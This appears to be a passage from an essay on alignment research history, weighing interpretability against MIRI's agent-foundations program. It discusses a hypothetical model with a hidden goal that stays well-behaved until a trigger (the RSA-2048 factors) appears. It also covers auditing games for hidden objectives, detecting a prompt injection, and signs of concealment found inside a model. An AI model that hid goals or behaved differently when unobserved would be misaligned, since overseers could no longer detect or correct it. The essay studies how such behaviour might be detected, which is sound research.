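Soares's worry about confused concepts also applies to inspection, because people who can see everything in a network may still not know which parts should alarm them. In the 2020 post that Shah answered, Filan similarly argued that transparency would be useful only if people knew what problems to look for and how to reason about them. He therefore wanted a theory of agents alongside transparency tools, with definitions of agency, belief and preference that people could apply to a network before running it.

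Filan called these structural definitions. He contrasted them with subjective definitions, which refer to an observer's beliefs or preferences, and performance-based ones, which refer to what the system does once it is running. The agent that plays CoinRun gives a made-up example of each:

| Kind of definition | The agent wants coins if ... |
|---|---|
| Structural | its weights contain a part that ranks possible moves by whether they lead to a coin, and that ranking decides the move |
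| Subjective | an observer finds it easiest to predict by assuming that it wants coins |
| Performance-based | it reaches the coin in nearly every level |

An agent could satisfy the performance-based definition with the coin always at the end of the level and still miss the coin when researchers moved it. Filan himself objected to such definitions because by the time anyone can apply them, the system may already be dangerous. He objected to subjective definitions because they do not refer to anything easy to measure. One published definition had both faults. It called a system an agent if people cannot usefully predict its behavior mechanically but can predict it by assuming it comes close to optimizing some objective.

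Filan's version of Christiano's secret password was the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knew how to factor. No training data could include these factors, but Filan expected them to appear in the world eventually. A model with a hidden goal could behave well until they appeared in its input.

He thought it was possible to turn some subjective definitions into structural ones, and used temperature as an example. Physicists define it as

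T = (∂E/∂S) at fixed volume and number of particles

where E is energy and S is entropy. Filan counted this as subjective, presumably because entropy can depend on how much an observer knows about the particles. But for almost all systems, a rational observer would get the same temperature from a thermometer. A structural definition of agency would similarly give people something to measure. Not every conversion helps, though. "It is scary if you are scared of it" becomes measurable if it means that the nearest person says yes when someone asks whether they are scared, but this doesn't help that person decide whether to be scared.

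Shah asked why many interpretability methods were acceptable when they also run the network. Filan replied that he was concerned about outputs connected to anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. He found these methods suspect but thought they could be fine, for example in a sandbox that reliably showed how the network would behave outside it. Allowing them in such cases makes his standard easier to meet, since feature visualization, probes and sparse autoencoders all run the network.

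### Ideal agents and actual ones

Shah also doubted that agent foundations was the right theory for understanding the agents that training produces. He argued that this requires a theory of arbitrary agents, not ideal ones. He thought MIRI's kind of theory might reveal what sorts of problems could arise, but he could imagine many other ways to find them.

Filan agreed that a theory of ideal agents would not be enough, but he thought a theory of very good agents would be, because developers could discard any system that was not a very good agent. He believed that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core, though not every intelligent system has to contain it. He admitted that his academic training might have biased him toward this view. His proposal works better the more often training produces very good agents. If training mostly produces capable systems with untidy goals, developers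 would have to discard nearly everything they made.

The head of technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant, had already raised a related objection to agent foundations in 2017. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix a fault in an AI system. He thought this research, once mature, had about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10 percent chance after allowing for the other research they might do. But he agreed with MIRI that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident in it.

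### Looking for goals and beliefs

In MIRI's 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues had simply said that a system has beliefs about a complex subject if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and has goals if it is optimizing some objective function. By this standard language models have beliefs about many subjects, but the definition is based on performance, so it doesn't show where in the model to look for them. The definition of goals depends on what "optimizing" means. A commenter on Soares's update complained that MIRI used the word for two things with little in common, finding the maximum of a function and an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences.

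Researchers have since made more progress on plans than on goals. The 2025 study that found path-extending filters in a Sokoban network's weights comes closest to what Filan wanted, because it describes planning in terms of the network's structure. Some theory helped, since people have to know what bidirectional search is to notice that a network does something like it. But bidirectional search comes from ordinary computer science, not a theory of ideal agents, and the network's search differed from the textbook version. That fits Shah's advice to study the agents that actually arise.

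The study did not have to discover the network's goal, because the rules of Sokoban specify where the boxes should go. Three of four teams found a model's hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game, but the organizers had put it there, so the teams knew there was something to find. An ordinary language model may have many tendencies that appear in different situations rather than a single objective. An auditor would then need a definition of a goal that covers such a mixture.

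Beliefs raise a different problem. The Jacobian lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized a prompt injection by producing a list of words the model was disposed to use. The same words might appear if the model was only considering whether the text was an injection. To show that the model believed it was, researchers would also have to show that the model relied on this conclusion when deciding what to do. They could reasonably test this by suppressing the representation and watching what changes, but that test is performance-based. It could meet Filan's relaxed standard if the researchers ran the model where it could do no harm, though they would learn only about the situations they tried.

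### Too late, and no replacement

By the early 2020s, Yudkowsky's main objection to interpretability was that it would arrive too late. In a discussion with anonymous participants that MIRI published in November 2021, he predicted that Olah would get far too little done before AGI came. He expected researchers to have only interesting pictures of a model's attention patterns when they needed to know whether it was plotting to kill them. Yet he considered Olah exceptional for working on something that could matter at all.

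Yudkowsky argued in a June 2022 essay that even good tools would not be enough. A laboratory that discovered a dangerous plan inside its model could refuse to run the model, but it still would not know how to build a safe one, and a less careful laboratory might soon build a dangerous one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* was less bleak. It supported attempts to reverse engineer networks, especially in case AGI was a long way off, but expressed doubt that they were on track to solve the problem if AGI came soon.

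Yudkowsky underestimated what the tools would show. Anthropic found signs of concealment inside Mythos Preview, which are much closer to the information he wanted than a picture of attention patterns is. Still, nobody could use the tools to establish that a model had no such plan. His argument about a less careful laboratory would apply to any method that only detects danger, so it is not really an objection to these tools.

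MIRI's alternative was not ready in time either. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon, but in December 2020 MIRI announced that the work had gone more slowly than hoped and that it was moving away from it. Outsiders cannot easily tell why, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private, partly out of concern that they might help others build more capable AI. Soares acknowledged that this would make it harder to get useful criticism.

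In January 2024 MIRI set its priorities as policy, communication and research, in that order. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's account, describes this as the least hopeless option for people who put the chance of disaster at about 99 percent and know that this probably won't work either. It adds that Shah and Christiano, who have thought about the problem for a long time, are much less pessimistic.

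Opinion elsewhere moved toward studying existing models. Mechanistic interpretability was one of the three research directions that most excited the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). They did not agree on which mistakes the AI safety movement had made, but among the most common answers was that it had relied too much on theoretical arguments.

The failure to build a capable system that people understand from the outset doesn't show that inspection will succeed, because both plans could fail. Yudkowsky and Soares came to believe that neither would be ready in time. Nor does the failure show that such a system is impossible, since a small group tried for a few years, mostly in private. Soares had allowed, in a footnote to the 2018 update, that the easiest path to AGI that people can align might run through descendants of deep learning. Inspection is now more valuable if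 it works, though no more likely to work, because developers have continued to train networks by gradient descent and tools for inspecting trained networks therefore apply to the systems that exist.
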